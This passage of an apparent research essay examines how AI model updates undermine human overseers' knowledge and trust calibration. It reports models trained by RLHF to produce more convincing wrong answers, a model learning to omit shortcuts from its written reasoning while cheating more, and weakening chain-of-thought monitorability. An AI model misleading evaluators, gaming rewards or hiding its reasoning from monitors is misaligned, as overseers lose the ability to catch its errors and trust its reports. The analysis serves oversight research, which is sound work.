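When the old model and its successor are both wrong, they may make the same mistake, which would help an overseer who remembers it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. When Llama 3.1 70B and a related model that also handles images were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

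Sharing a developer raised agreement between models surprisingly little, by 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after adjusting for accuracy and, on the second, for other features such as design. Most of the agreement was common to models in general. By contrast, Desai and colleagues found writing style distinctive enough to identify the lab. An overseer who switches to another company's model may therefore lose most of her cues but still be able to use much of what she knows about tempting mistakes.

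More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. The trend suggests that overseers' knowledge of a model's errors might stay useful for longer as models improve. Later studies also found shared errors on specialist questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors on hard science questions, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

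It is not clear how much of this counts as knowledge of a model. If nearly every model chooses the same wrong option, people may choose it too, and a good lawyer would recognise it as a common mistake without ever having used AI.

Entire areas of weakness can disappear over several generations. *ProbeLLM* (2026) used an automated search to find questions that models fail on and grouped the failures by topic. It found 16 groups for GPT-3.5 and five for GPT-5.2, while the average error rate fell from 75% to 29%. An overseer who still checked for all of GPT-3.5's weaknesses would waste much of her time, although the counts don't show whether GPT-5.2's five groups were among GPT-3.5's 16.

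Figures on shared wrong answers also leave out new errors, which worry critics of updates most. They cover only questions that both models got wrong. In the example of 1,000 cases, that includes the 90 persistent errors but none of the 60 new ones. Even if both models gave identical wrong answers on all 90, an overseer who knew those answers would have no warning of the other 60.

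## Whether overseers notice a change and revise their trust

An overseer with an outdated mental model can still correct it. She may learn of the change from the developer's announcement, notice that the outputs look different, or come across one of the new errors. She then has to lower her trust in the right cases and check more of them. Most experiments on these steps have used crowd workers and students who had only minutes of experience with the old system, so they are better evidence of how people in general react to a change than of how professional overseers do.

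### A hidden change of model

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther tested whether people could tell, without being told, that a face-recognition model had changed. They asked 252 people online to identify sitters in portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight rounds, the software returned a ranked list of faces similar to the one in a photo, and the participant looked for other pictures of the same person. Each round used either a 2017 Microsoft model or its 2021 successor, chosen at random. From the second round on, participants also judged whether the model had changed since the previous round.

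Participants' judgments of whether the model had changed were right 48.87% of the time, about the same as chance. When the model had changed, they said so in 56.98% of cases. When it had stayed the same, they said so in only 38.38% and reported a change in the other 61.62%. Counting reports of real changes as hits and reports of imaginary ones as false alarms gives a d′ of about −0.12. The paper describes participants as better at identifying changes than at noticing that there was none. A simpler reading is that they tended to report a change whether or not there had been one.

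In a small benchmark, the old model returned about 378 faces per photo and the new one about 20. The screen on which participants compared two rounds showed both counts, so anyone who had realised that the count depended on the model would probably have got most of the comparisons right. But neither the count nor the waiting time had a significant effect on participants' answers, even though the researchers had added a 12-second delay to some rounds.

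Participants judged the model mainly by how accurate it had seemed. This was a poor guide, because each match they thought they had found raised their rating of the model by about 24 points on a scale from −100 to 100, while using the newer model raised it by only about 14. Whether there was a match to find depended a good deal on the photo, so going from a hard photo to an easy one could feel like getting a new model.

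On average, people noticed the improvement. They rated the new model at 33.62 and the old one at 18.32 without knowing which was which. They also found 62.64% of the true matches in the new model's lists, compared with 56.05% in the old one's. Their precision, the share of faces they marked as matches that were correct, barely changed (80.59% and 81.10%). The increase in true matches found may have little to do with the model's better judgement, since it is easier to find a face among 20 than among 378.

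Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to what people did. Those who believed it compared about as many faces and spent about as long on the task as those who didn't. They scrolled through two more results on average, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048). The actual model mattered more. People using the newer one scrolled through 11.6 fewer results and finished almost 17 seconds sooner.

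So people adjusted to the outputs in front of them without knowing which model they were using. That is enough when the change is visible in the outputs, as with a shorter list. It doesn't help a doctor whose software has started to make errors on elderly patients, because a wrong prediction looks the same as a right one.

The task made a change in the model unusually hard to notice. Participants saw a different photo in almost every round, the model could switch back and forth, and nobody told them which matches were correct. They had also never used the old model before, so they had no settled idea of its behavior to compare with the new model's.

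### Experienced users with two models side by side

The same researchers then studied ten people who did have such a mental picture. All ten had recently used the face search on Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits. Until then, the search had always run the 2017 model. When the site added the newer model and a button for switching between the two, the researchers told the users that the model was new but not how it differed. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photos with both models and kept a diary.

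The users preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. Despite their experience, they disagreed about what had changed. One thought the new model matched eyes, ears and mouths better, another that it focused on facial hair, and a third that it looked at hairstyles first. One suspected it read words written on the photos. Some believed the old model was slower. Both took equally long to search, but the old one returned hundreds of faces, which took longer to look through. Another user saw little difference.

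An overseer would use theories like these to decide what to check. Someone who believes that a model handles beards well will check its matches for bearded people less carefully. The theories can't all have been right, and the users had no systematic way to find out which were. The study did not measure whether the users identified more people correctly, so it can't show that their theories did harm.

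Some of their observations were still sound and useful. One user found a match that the old model ranked second and the new one missed, and another found the reverse. They could notice these differences only by running both models on the same photo, as the Cleveland researchers did with their scans, but most overseers see only the successor's output.

### When the explanations change

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, had people judge 30 cases with an AI's help. After 15 cases, they told participants that the AI was updating and made them wait for it, so participants did not have to notice the change on their own. Each recommendation came with an explanation listing the two facts that had counted most towards it. After the update, some participants saw the explanations the old model would have given, while for others one or both facts usually changed. All participants got the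 same recommendations, which were the ones the old model would have made.

One experiment was about whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject few participants knew much about. Two more were about whether borrowers would default on a loan, and most people have some idea of what should matter there. In one of the loan experiments, the old model's explanations cited facts that people considered irrelevant, such as the borrower's state or the month of the loan, and an update could replace them with sensible ones, such as income and credit score. In the other, an update could replace sensible facts with irrelevant ones.

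People who understood the old model were the ones who noticed when its explanations changed. Before the update, Wang and Yin asked three questions about how the model worked, and 330 of the 1,167 people whose data they kept answered all three correctly. Within this group, in the loan experiments, people whose explanations had changed completely reported a clearly larger change than those whose explanations had stayed the same, by about 0.98 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.48 in the other. People who had answered fewer questions correctly showed no such difference. This suggests that experience helps, since a newcomer has no old explanations to compare with the new ones. But attentive people probably both learned the old model better and noticed more, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

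Noticing the change did not affect how often people followed the AI. Their final answers agreed with its recommendations about as often when the explanations had changed completely as when they had not changed at all, even among those who had understood the old model best. People did change what they said about the AI. In the loan experiments, they reported trusting it more when its explanations had become sensible and less when the explanations had become irrelevant.

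It would be unfair to call this a mistake, because the recommendations were equally good in every group, and anyone who had followed them less often because of the explanations would have gained nothing. But participants couldn't know that, since Wang and Yin never told them which answers were right. An overseer whose loan software suddenly cites the month of the application has good reason to check more of its output, and these participants gave little sign that they would. The measure was also imprecise, because it counted every final answer that matched the AI's, including those that participants had reached before they saw the recommendation.

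In Wang and Yin's study, among people who had understood the old model, those who thought the explanations had changed more also believed the new model was more accurate. The researchers suggest that people expect an update to be an improvement and so read a big change as a big improvement. Hatherley feared that doctors would make the same assumption about the latest version. If overseers share it, an update that visibly changes a model could raise their trust just when their old knowledge is least reliable.

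### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

People sometimes change their habits when they know they have a new model. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied almost 140,000 conversations between the public and OpenAI's models on a free website. They separated the wording of each opening request, such as "Can you help me with", from its subject, such as an essay or a program.

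New users tried different wordings at first but settled on a few within three to five sessions, and these habits lasted. Typical phrases were later roughly 5 to 50 times as common among people who had used them early as among those who had not.

The website offered only GPT-3.5 until it added GPT-4 in October 2023, and 246 people used both models enough for a comparison. In their last few sessions with GPT-3.5, most of them worded their requests in almost the same way each time. Their first requests to GPT-4 differed from these much more, about as much as a newcomer's early requests differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a new model can lead users to start exploring again.

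Gradual changes in a person's wording could produce the same result, because the study compares late GPT-3.5 requests with each other and then with later GPT-4 requests. People may also have used GPT-4 for different jobs, and the same study found that they word requests differently for different jobs. A comparison with people who stayed on GPT-3.5 over the same weeks would help rule out both explanations.

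Even if the conclusion is right, the logs show only what people typed. An overseer who tries new phrasings on GPT-4 may still accept its answers just as she accepted GPT-3.5's. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether people checked the answers more often or caught more errors. At most, the result suggests that people who choose a new model regard some of what they know as provisional.

### Trust carries over to new work

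*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much of people's trust in an AI carries over when the task changes. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, in random order, with ten items of each. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. For every item, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, learned the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

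People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People who thought the AI was more accurate also let it answer more often.

The researchers treat any carry-over as a mistake because, they argue, a rational person would start each task afresh. That seems too strict. Someone who doesn't know how well an AI handles grammar can reasonably take its success with pictures as a sign of general quality. The inference misled participants in this experiment because everyone saw each level of accuracy once. After the 90% task, the next one averaged 45%, and after the 30% task it averaged 75%. Optimism was least justified right after the AI had done best, but participants had no way to know this.

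Nobody in the experiment received an updated model. The closest real case is a successor that handles additional tasks, like the chest X-ray tool that went from covering three types of lesion to nine. Its users may well have extended some of their trust in its results on the original three types to the six they had never used it for.

Some carry-over is surely right when a successor does the same work. In many of the updates that researchers have measured, the new model was much more likely to get a case wrong if the old model had too. But the right amount varies from update to update, and an overseer has no obvious way of knowing it in advance.

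### How much a year of experience should count

The February study also compared people's estimates with a mathematical ideal, which shows why experience can make an overseer slow to revise. Suppose that she begins with a belief p that the model will be right, and that she holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen S results. After c more right answers and f more wrong ones, her belief should be

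(S·p + c) / (S + c + f).

In a made-up example, a model was right on 95% of a certain kind of case, and its successor is right on 85%. Three overseers each check 100 of the successor's outputs and find 15 errors.

| Overseer | Starting belief | S | Belief after 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, unaware of the update | 95% | 1,000 | 94.1% |
| Experienced, and discounts her old evidence | 95% | 10 | 85.9% |
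| Newcomer | 50% | 10 | 81.8% |

The first overseer reasons correctly from what she believes, but she is still badly wrong because she thinks all 1,100 outputs she has seen came from one model, when only the last 100 came from the model she is using. The second overseer ends up closer to the truth than either the first or the newcomer. The first overseer's experience harms her judgment only because nobody has told her to discount it.

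People do not follow the formula closely. Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. These replies reveal each person's S. Participants moved their estimates about half as far as they should have, given their own S.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in August in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that this average combines two kinds of response. After 67.3% of the items, people did not change their estimate. When they did change it, they moved about as far as the formula required (a slope of 0.95, where 1 is ideal, compared with 0.49 for all responses together). The 0.95 slope overstates how well people learn, because it excludes the times they should have changed their estimate but didn't.

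Some people never changed their estimate in all 30 items, even though the AI's results contradicted their beliefs about as much as everyone else's. Their estimates were off by 29.5 points on average at both the start and the end of a task. The others' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

People whose estimates don't change may still have learned something, since they may round to the nearest ten or tire of answering the same question 30 times. If the pattern is real, though, an organisation that asks its overseers how far they trust a successor should look at individual answers, because a five-point fall in the average could mean that everybody has revised a little, or that a few have revised a lot and the rest not at all.

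### When reliability changes midway

Research on older kinds of automation more closely resembles an unannounced update, because the same aid becomes better or worse while people are using it. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated adviser. After every ship, students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated its chance of being right about the next one. The adviser's reliability changed without warning, for instance from 90% or 60% to 75%, or back and forth between 95% and 55%.

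On average, the students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind and never quite caught up. The latest result also swayed them strongly. Strickland and colleagues compared several accounts of how people learn, most of them based on some form of adjustment. In the simplest,

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate),

where the result is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The account that usually fitted best gives each person a slow estimate and a fast one. The person goes by the slow estimate until the two are far enough apart to suggest that something has changed, and then switches to the fast one.

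In most conditions the slow learning rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.03. At 0.03, a person needs about 23 results to close half the gap between an old estimate and the new reliability, and at 0.01 about 69. A large change in reliability can speed this up by bringing in the fast estimate, but a small one may not.

This could help to explain the most relevant finding for oversight, which comes from an experiment where the adviser started at 90%, got worse for 40 ships and then recovered. The researchers counted the students whose estimates a flat line fitted best, meaning that they showed no learning. (The percentages leave out students whom no single account clearly fitted best.)

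| Reliability during the drop | Increase in errors | Students who showed no learning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Sevenfold | 4% |
| 50% | Fivefold | 26% |
| 70% | Threefold | 47% |

Almost everyone responded when the adviser's accuracy fell from 90% to 30%. When its errors tripled, nearly half of the students carried on as before, although they saw the right answer every time. Updates to good models rarely cause a fall as large as the first. They are more likely to cause moderate rises in errors on particular kinds of case, and overseers seldom see the right answer every time. The researchers had told the students beforehand that the adviser had a record of 90%, which gave them a reason to keep trusting it that overseers lack.

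### Losing trust and regaining it

After an update, an overseer may trust the successor too much on some cases and too little on others. It would be useful to know which mistake people correct sooner.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found that drivers lost trust in a self-driving car faster than they regained it. Forty people watched videos in a simulator while the car drove itself. On one drive, the car twice swerved hard towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust, which they rated eight times per drive, fell at once, then recovered completely but more slowly. It made no difference whether the swerves came early or late in the drive.

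The drivers' behavior changed faster than the trust they reported. They watched the road more as soon as the car began to swerve, and went back to watching it less as soon as the swerving stopped, even though their trust was still recovering. However, drivers can easily tell when a car starts or stops swerving, while most of a language model's errors are much harder to notice.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, compared improvement and decline more evenly. Their 80 participants judged whether a pattern had more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 patterns, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. Stated trust did not change significantly in either group.

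Their behaviour followed the aid a little. When it disagreed with them, those with the improving aid switched to its answer more often as time went on, and those with the declining aid switched less often. Over the whole session the fitted trends amount to a rise of about 10 percentage points and a fall of about 15, for an aid whose reliability had changed by 50. Neither trend was significant by itself, although the difference between them was. So there is no good evidence here that people correct one mistake faster than the other, only that they correct both slowly. (Participants' final answers also tracked the aid's reliability, but this is weak evidence of learning, because following a better aid at the same rate produces better answers.)

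Holland and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers, which might explain why trust stayed flat. But *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a similar experiment with immediate feedback, and trust did not follow reliability there either. The aid's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but trust then declined in both groups, even as one group's aid improved.

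The drivers regained their trust fully, whereas these participants gained none. This may be because the drivers had already spent two drives with a car that mostly worked, but people whose aid began at 50% had no good record to return to. An overseer who has long distrusted a model on some kind of case would be in the same position as these participants if a successor became good at those cases without any announcement.

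In both lines of work, changes in people's stated trust did not match changes in their behaviour. Holland and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour somewhat but reported the same trust, whereas Wang and Yin's reported different trust but kept following the AI as before. Asking overseers whether they trust the new version is therefore a poor substitute for counting how many of its errors they catch.

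Even people who know exactly how often an AI fails may react weakly. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI's attempts to draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong, and then gave them a summary of the results. People could next bid for the chance to use the AI on a diagram themselves, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded. Someone who expected it to succeed as often as before should have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21. Seeing four more errors out of ten lowered the bids by 6 cents instead of 20. (Low bids could be sensible, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they could, but this doesn't obviously explain why the gaps between the groups were so small.)

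Whether the AI had failed on the simplest or the most complex diagrams also made no significant difference. An overseer who sees a model fail on easy work ought to infer that its error boundary is not where she would expect, and she may well need to be more cautious elsewhere. These participants seem to have responded mostly to the number of errors.

### What an overseer sees when she checks one output in twenty

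Almost all these experiments, like the Marvin game, showed people the outcome of every case, or at least the AI's answer beside their own. Overseers get much less information about the cases where they trust the AI, because they check those cases less.

Suppose an overseer spot-checks a random 1 in 20 outputs of a kind she trusts, and her checks never miss an error. After an update, 5% of these outputs are wrong. The chance that any given output is both wrong and checked is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400, so she sees her first error after 400 outputs on average. By then the model has made about 20 errors, 19 of which she did not check. There is a 5% chance she will see nothing wrong in the first 1,200 outputs.

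If an overseer checks a share s of the outputs and a share e of all outputs are wrong, then on average she sees her first error after 1/(s·e) outputs, and 1/s − 1 errors get through before it. The number that get through doesn't depend on the error rate, because a worse successor makes errors faster but she also finds out proportionally sooner.

| Share checked | Outputs until she sees an error, if 5% are wrong | Errors that get through first |
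|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 100 | 4 |
| 1 in 20 | 400 | 19 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 99 |

One error is only weak evidence that the error rate has risen. If the old model was wrong on 1% of these outputs, her spot checks would have caught an error from it about once in every 2,000 outputs. One error in 20 checks is only about 2.3 times as likely at an error rate of 5% as at 1%. If she had thought there was a 10% chance that the new model was worse on these cases, she should now put it at about 20%.

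If further errors turn up at the expected pace of one for every 20 checks, she needs three of them before she should think the model has probably got worse. Even if she reasons perfectly, that takes about 1,200 outputs, during which 57 errors get through. It will take longer if she moves her estimates as slowly as the students who classified ships. At a learning rate of 0.03, closing half the gap takes 23 checked outputs, or 460 outputs in all, since she checks one in 20.

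Knowing about the update helps overseers notice harmful changes sooner. An overseer who has read that there is a new version, and so starts with even odds that these cases have got worse, should raise that chance to about 70% after the first error. She reaches a reasonable suspicion about 800 outputs earlier than a colleague who wasn't told, and 38 fewer errors get through. A display that revealed harmful updates could also eliminate her remaining delay of 400 outputs.

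Unwarranted distrust is much easier to correct from the evidence than unwarranted trust. Suppose the old model was wrong on 40% of some other kind of output, so the overseer checks every one, and the successor is wrong on only 5%. In the first 20 outputs she expects eight errors and finds about one. If the error rate were still 40%, the chance of finding one or fewer would be about 1 in 2,000. Twenty outputs are therefore enough to show that the model has improved, while 400 outputs of a kind she trusts are barely enough to raise a doubt.

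This is contrary to the pattern in the driving simulator, where people lost trust quickly and took longer to regain it. The drivers saw every swerve, whereas an overseer who spot-checks a trusted model sees evidence against it so slowly that she has little reason to lose trust, even if she is quick to do so. Whether overtrust or undertrust lasts longer will therefore depend on how much the overseer checks as well as on her psychology.

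Overseers who distrust a model can correct unwarranted distrust only if they look at what the model produced. The doctor who works out her younger patients' cases herself, without comparing her answers with the software's, will never find out that the software no longer makes errors on them.

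## When retraining changes how errors look

After an update, a model can make errors on the same cases as before, but the errors can be harder to catch. If retraining removes a warning sign, such as a hedge or a clumsy argument, without fixing the fault behind it, overseers see fewer warning signs and may conclude that the model has improved.

Suppose an old model errs on 200 of 1,000 outputs. It hedges on 80% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones, and the overseer checks every output that contains a hedge. The table compares two possible successors. One makes as many errors but hedges on only 20% of them. The other makes 50 errors and hedges at the same rates as the old model.

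| | Old model | Successor that hedges less | Successor that errs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs she checks | 240 | 120 | 135 |
| Errors she catches | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 160 | 10 |
| Error rate among outputs without a hedge | 5.3% | 18.2% | 1.2% |

The overseer can hardly tell these successors apart. With either one, she checks about half as much as before and catches 40 errors. But she misses 16 times as many errors with the successor that hedges less as with the other.

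The successor's hedges still help the overseer find errors. When she uses them to choose 120 outputs to check, she catches 40 errors, while a newcomer who checked 120 at random would catch 24. But she now checks too few outputs. A newcomer who checked 240 at random, as many as she used to check, would catch 48.

Fewer warnings can also mean that the successor cheats less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An overseer who moved to such a model would see fewer signs of cheating, but she couldn't tell from their number alone whether the model cheated less or its cheating was harder to spot.

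### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, the developer trains a reward model to predict those ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A model can raise its score by being right more often or by looking right more often. If raters penalize the same signs of error that overseers rely on, training will tend to remove those signs.

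Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Participants in both tasks didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

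For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the public's general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

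RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts a good deal.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

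The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only the questions and problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the errors had become more convincing rather than moved to new cases. With the first reward model, the share of these errors that evaluators caught fell from 59.0% to 34.9%, and their verdicts overall were less accurate than chance. The evaluators put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes for both versions' answers, and they spent slightly longer on the retrained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

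Several familiar signs of error had faded after RLHF. The old model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence irrelevant to the question. The retrained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more plausible. The old model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some of the retrained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, evaluators accepted the retrained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, but not the old model's, which passed 58.3%.

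The evaluators lacked long experience with the old model, so the study doesn't measure transfer. It does show that an update can make general checking skills less effective, not just an overseer's knowledge of one model. A newcomer would also rely on these general skills, such as spotting a contradiction or testing a program.

### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious flaws in the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The language model saw only a short piece of the passage. In about 87% of cases, that piece did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could do little except guess and make the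 guess persuasive.

They then reran the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original study. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the passages again, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on both the missing text and the older model or other details of the set-up.

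Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers have limited information too. This is a fair defence of hiding the passage from the reward model, since nobody reads about 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. It is a weaker defence of hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, something a developer would normally try to avoid.

So the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading. The critics still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in real products optimised for user feedback. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two settings.

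The evaluators' results still support the narrower claim that people who put in as much effort as before caught fewer of the retrained model's errors, however the model came to make them so convincing. But the flawed set-up may have caused some of the changes in how those errors looked. A model that can't see the passage has to invent its quotations, and a 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

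Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. Both sides' results therefore suggest that the danger is greatest when training rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. If a model writes that it will special-case the tests instead of fixing the program, its overseer has an unusually clear cue.

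*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally weakened this cue in a training run. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

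An overseer who counted open mentions of shortcuts would probably have concluded that the model was taking about 61% fewer of them. To see how wrong she would have been, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a fixed amount of work at the start of training. The published figures don't give the number at the end of training, but they allow two rough estimates.

| | Start | End, if open mentions fell by 61% | End, if shortcuts rose by 26% |
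|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentions | 888 | 346 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it does not mention | 112 | 198 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 544 | 1,260 |

The estimates disagree because Google measured terms in the reasoning and features of the solutions, and neither is a direct count of shortcuts. For example, the model might still mention most shortcuts but use fewer words about each. If the first estimate is right, shortcuts have become rarer, as the overseer believes, but by less than she thinks. If the second is right, they have become more common. The number of shortcuts she can't see rises by about three quarters on the first estimate and quadruples on the second.

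A more careful overseer might know that about 89% of the old model's shortcuts came with a mention, and scale up her count to allow for the rest. But by the end of training only 64% do, so her estimate would be 28% too low even if she noticed every mention. If she relied on mentions alone, the share of shortcuts she caught would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%.

In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But the affected run was small and not part of any production model, and Google did not test whether human overseers were misled. Google presents the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

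### Changes in readable reasoning between models

Written reasoning can also become less informative without any such accident. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. If a model gets better at working without written reasoning, an overseer could have no cue to read. Better control over its reasoning could let it write something that looks normal but hides the problem.

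The researchers found that different parts of development affect these abilities. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, affects the first ability. A common measure of success at this stage is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control over the reasoning.

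The effect of pretraining matters most for overseers, because lower perplexity is one of developers' main goals for a new generation. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and argues that all leading labs should publish how the two measures change together in their own models. Still, a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may write it out anyway. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, and neither shows how many errors a human reader would catch.

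The effect of later training is less predictable. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, and that this control fell quickly with more post-training, the stage after pretraining. The later study found that reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, can increase it. So an overseer who knows only that a successor has had more post-training can't tell whether its reasoning has become more or less trustworthy.

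Control also does not rise steadily from one release to the next. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. Its overseers could have read its reasoning for months without knowing how much the model could shape it.

An update could also change the model's behaviour itself without much reinforcement learning. An informal research note from Google DeepMind reports that most of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. If so, a seemingly minor round of fine-tuning may deserve as much attention from overseers as a round of reinforcement learning.

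Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned of this kind of loss in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called readable reasoning a possibly fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that by September 2026, safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. The UK's AI Security Institute has come to a similar conclusion about new models in general, warning in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening.

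Reading the model's reasoning may still be worthwhile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring reasoning caught more than monitoring actions alone, and that longer reasoning was generally more revealing. If a successor's reasoning is much shorter, a lack of suspicious passages is therefore probably weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Learning new cues

Overseers who lose one cue can look for another, as most of the experienced readers of AI text did when they moved to a new model. In Wen's experiment, the retrained models' errors contained some possible cues. The models' wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic than the old model's, and some of their wrong answers relied on invented quotations that a reader could have checked against the passage.

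But the published comparison covers only wrong programs, so it doesn't show whether tangled code is a useful cue. To find out, an overseer would need to see a fair number of right and wrong programs and to know reliably which were which.

Her own routine checks may not provide that information. If she had judged the retrained model's programs by the few simple tests she usually wrote, some wrong programs would have passed, and she would have learned to trust tangled code. She needs a stronger check, such as the tests that came with the study's programming problems, which averaged 34 per problem. In other fields, that check might be a review by a second specialist with plenty of time, or the eventual outcome of the case.

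She also has to apply this check to outputs that had no warning sign. If she keeps checking only hedged outputs, she will learn how often those are wrong but not how many errors occur without a hedge.

Noticing that something has changed can take fairly little checking. In the example at the start, 18.2% of the outputs without a hedge are wrong if the successor has merely stopped hedging, and 1.2% if it has really improved. If the overseer checks 20 of these outputs at random, she has a 98% chance of finding at least one error in the first case and a 21% chance in the second. Finding several errors would show that the successor has merely stopped hedging.

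Learning a replacement cue takes much more work. She would have to check about 110 outputs to collect 20 wrong ones that have no hedge. At 27 minutes per full check, as in an earlier example, that is about 50 hours for one kind of work. She may still not find a cue, because the 20 errors need not have anything visible in common.

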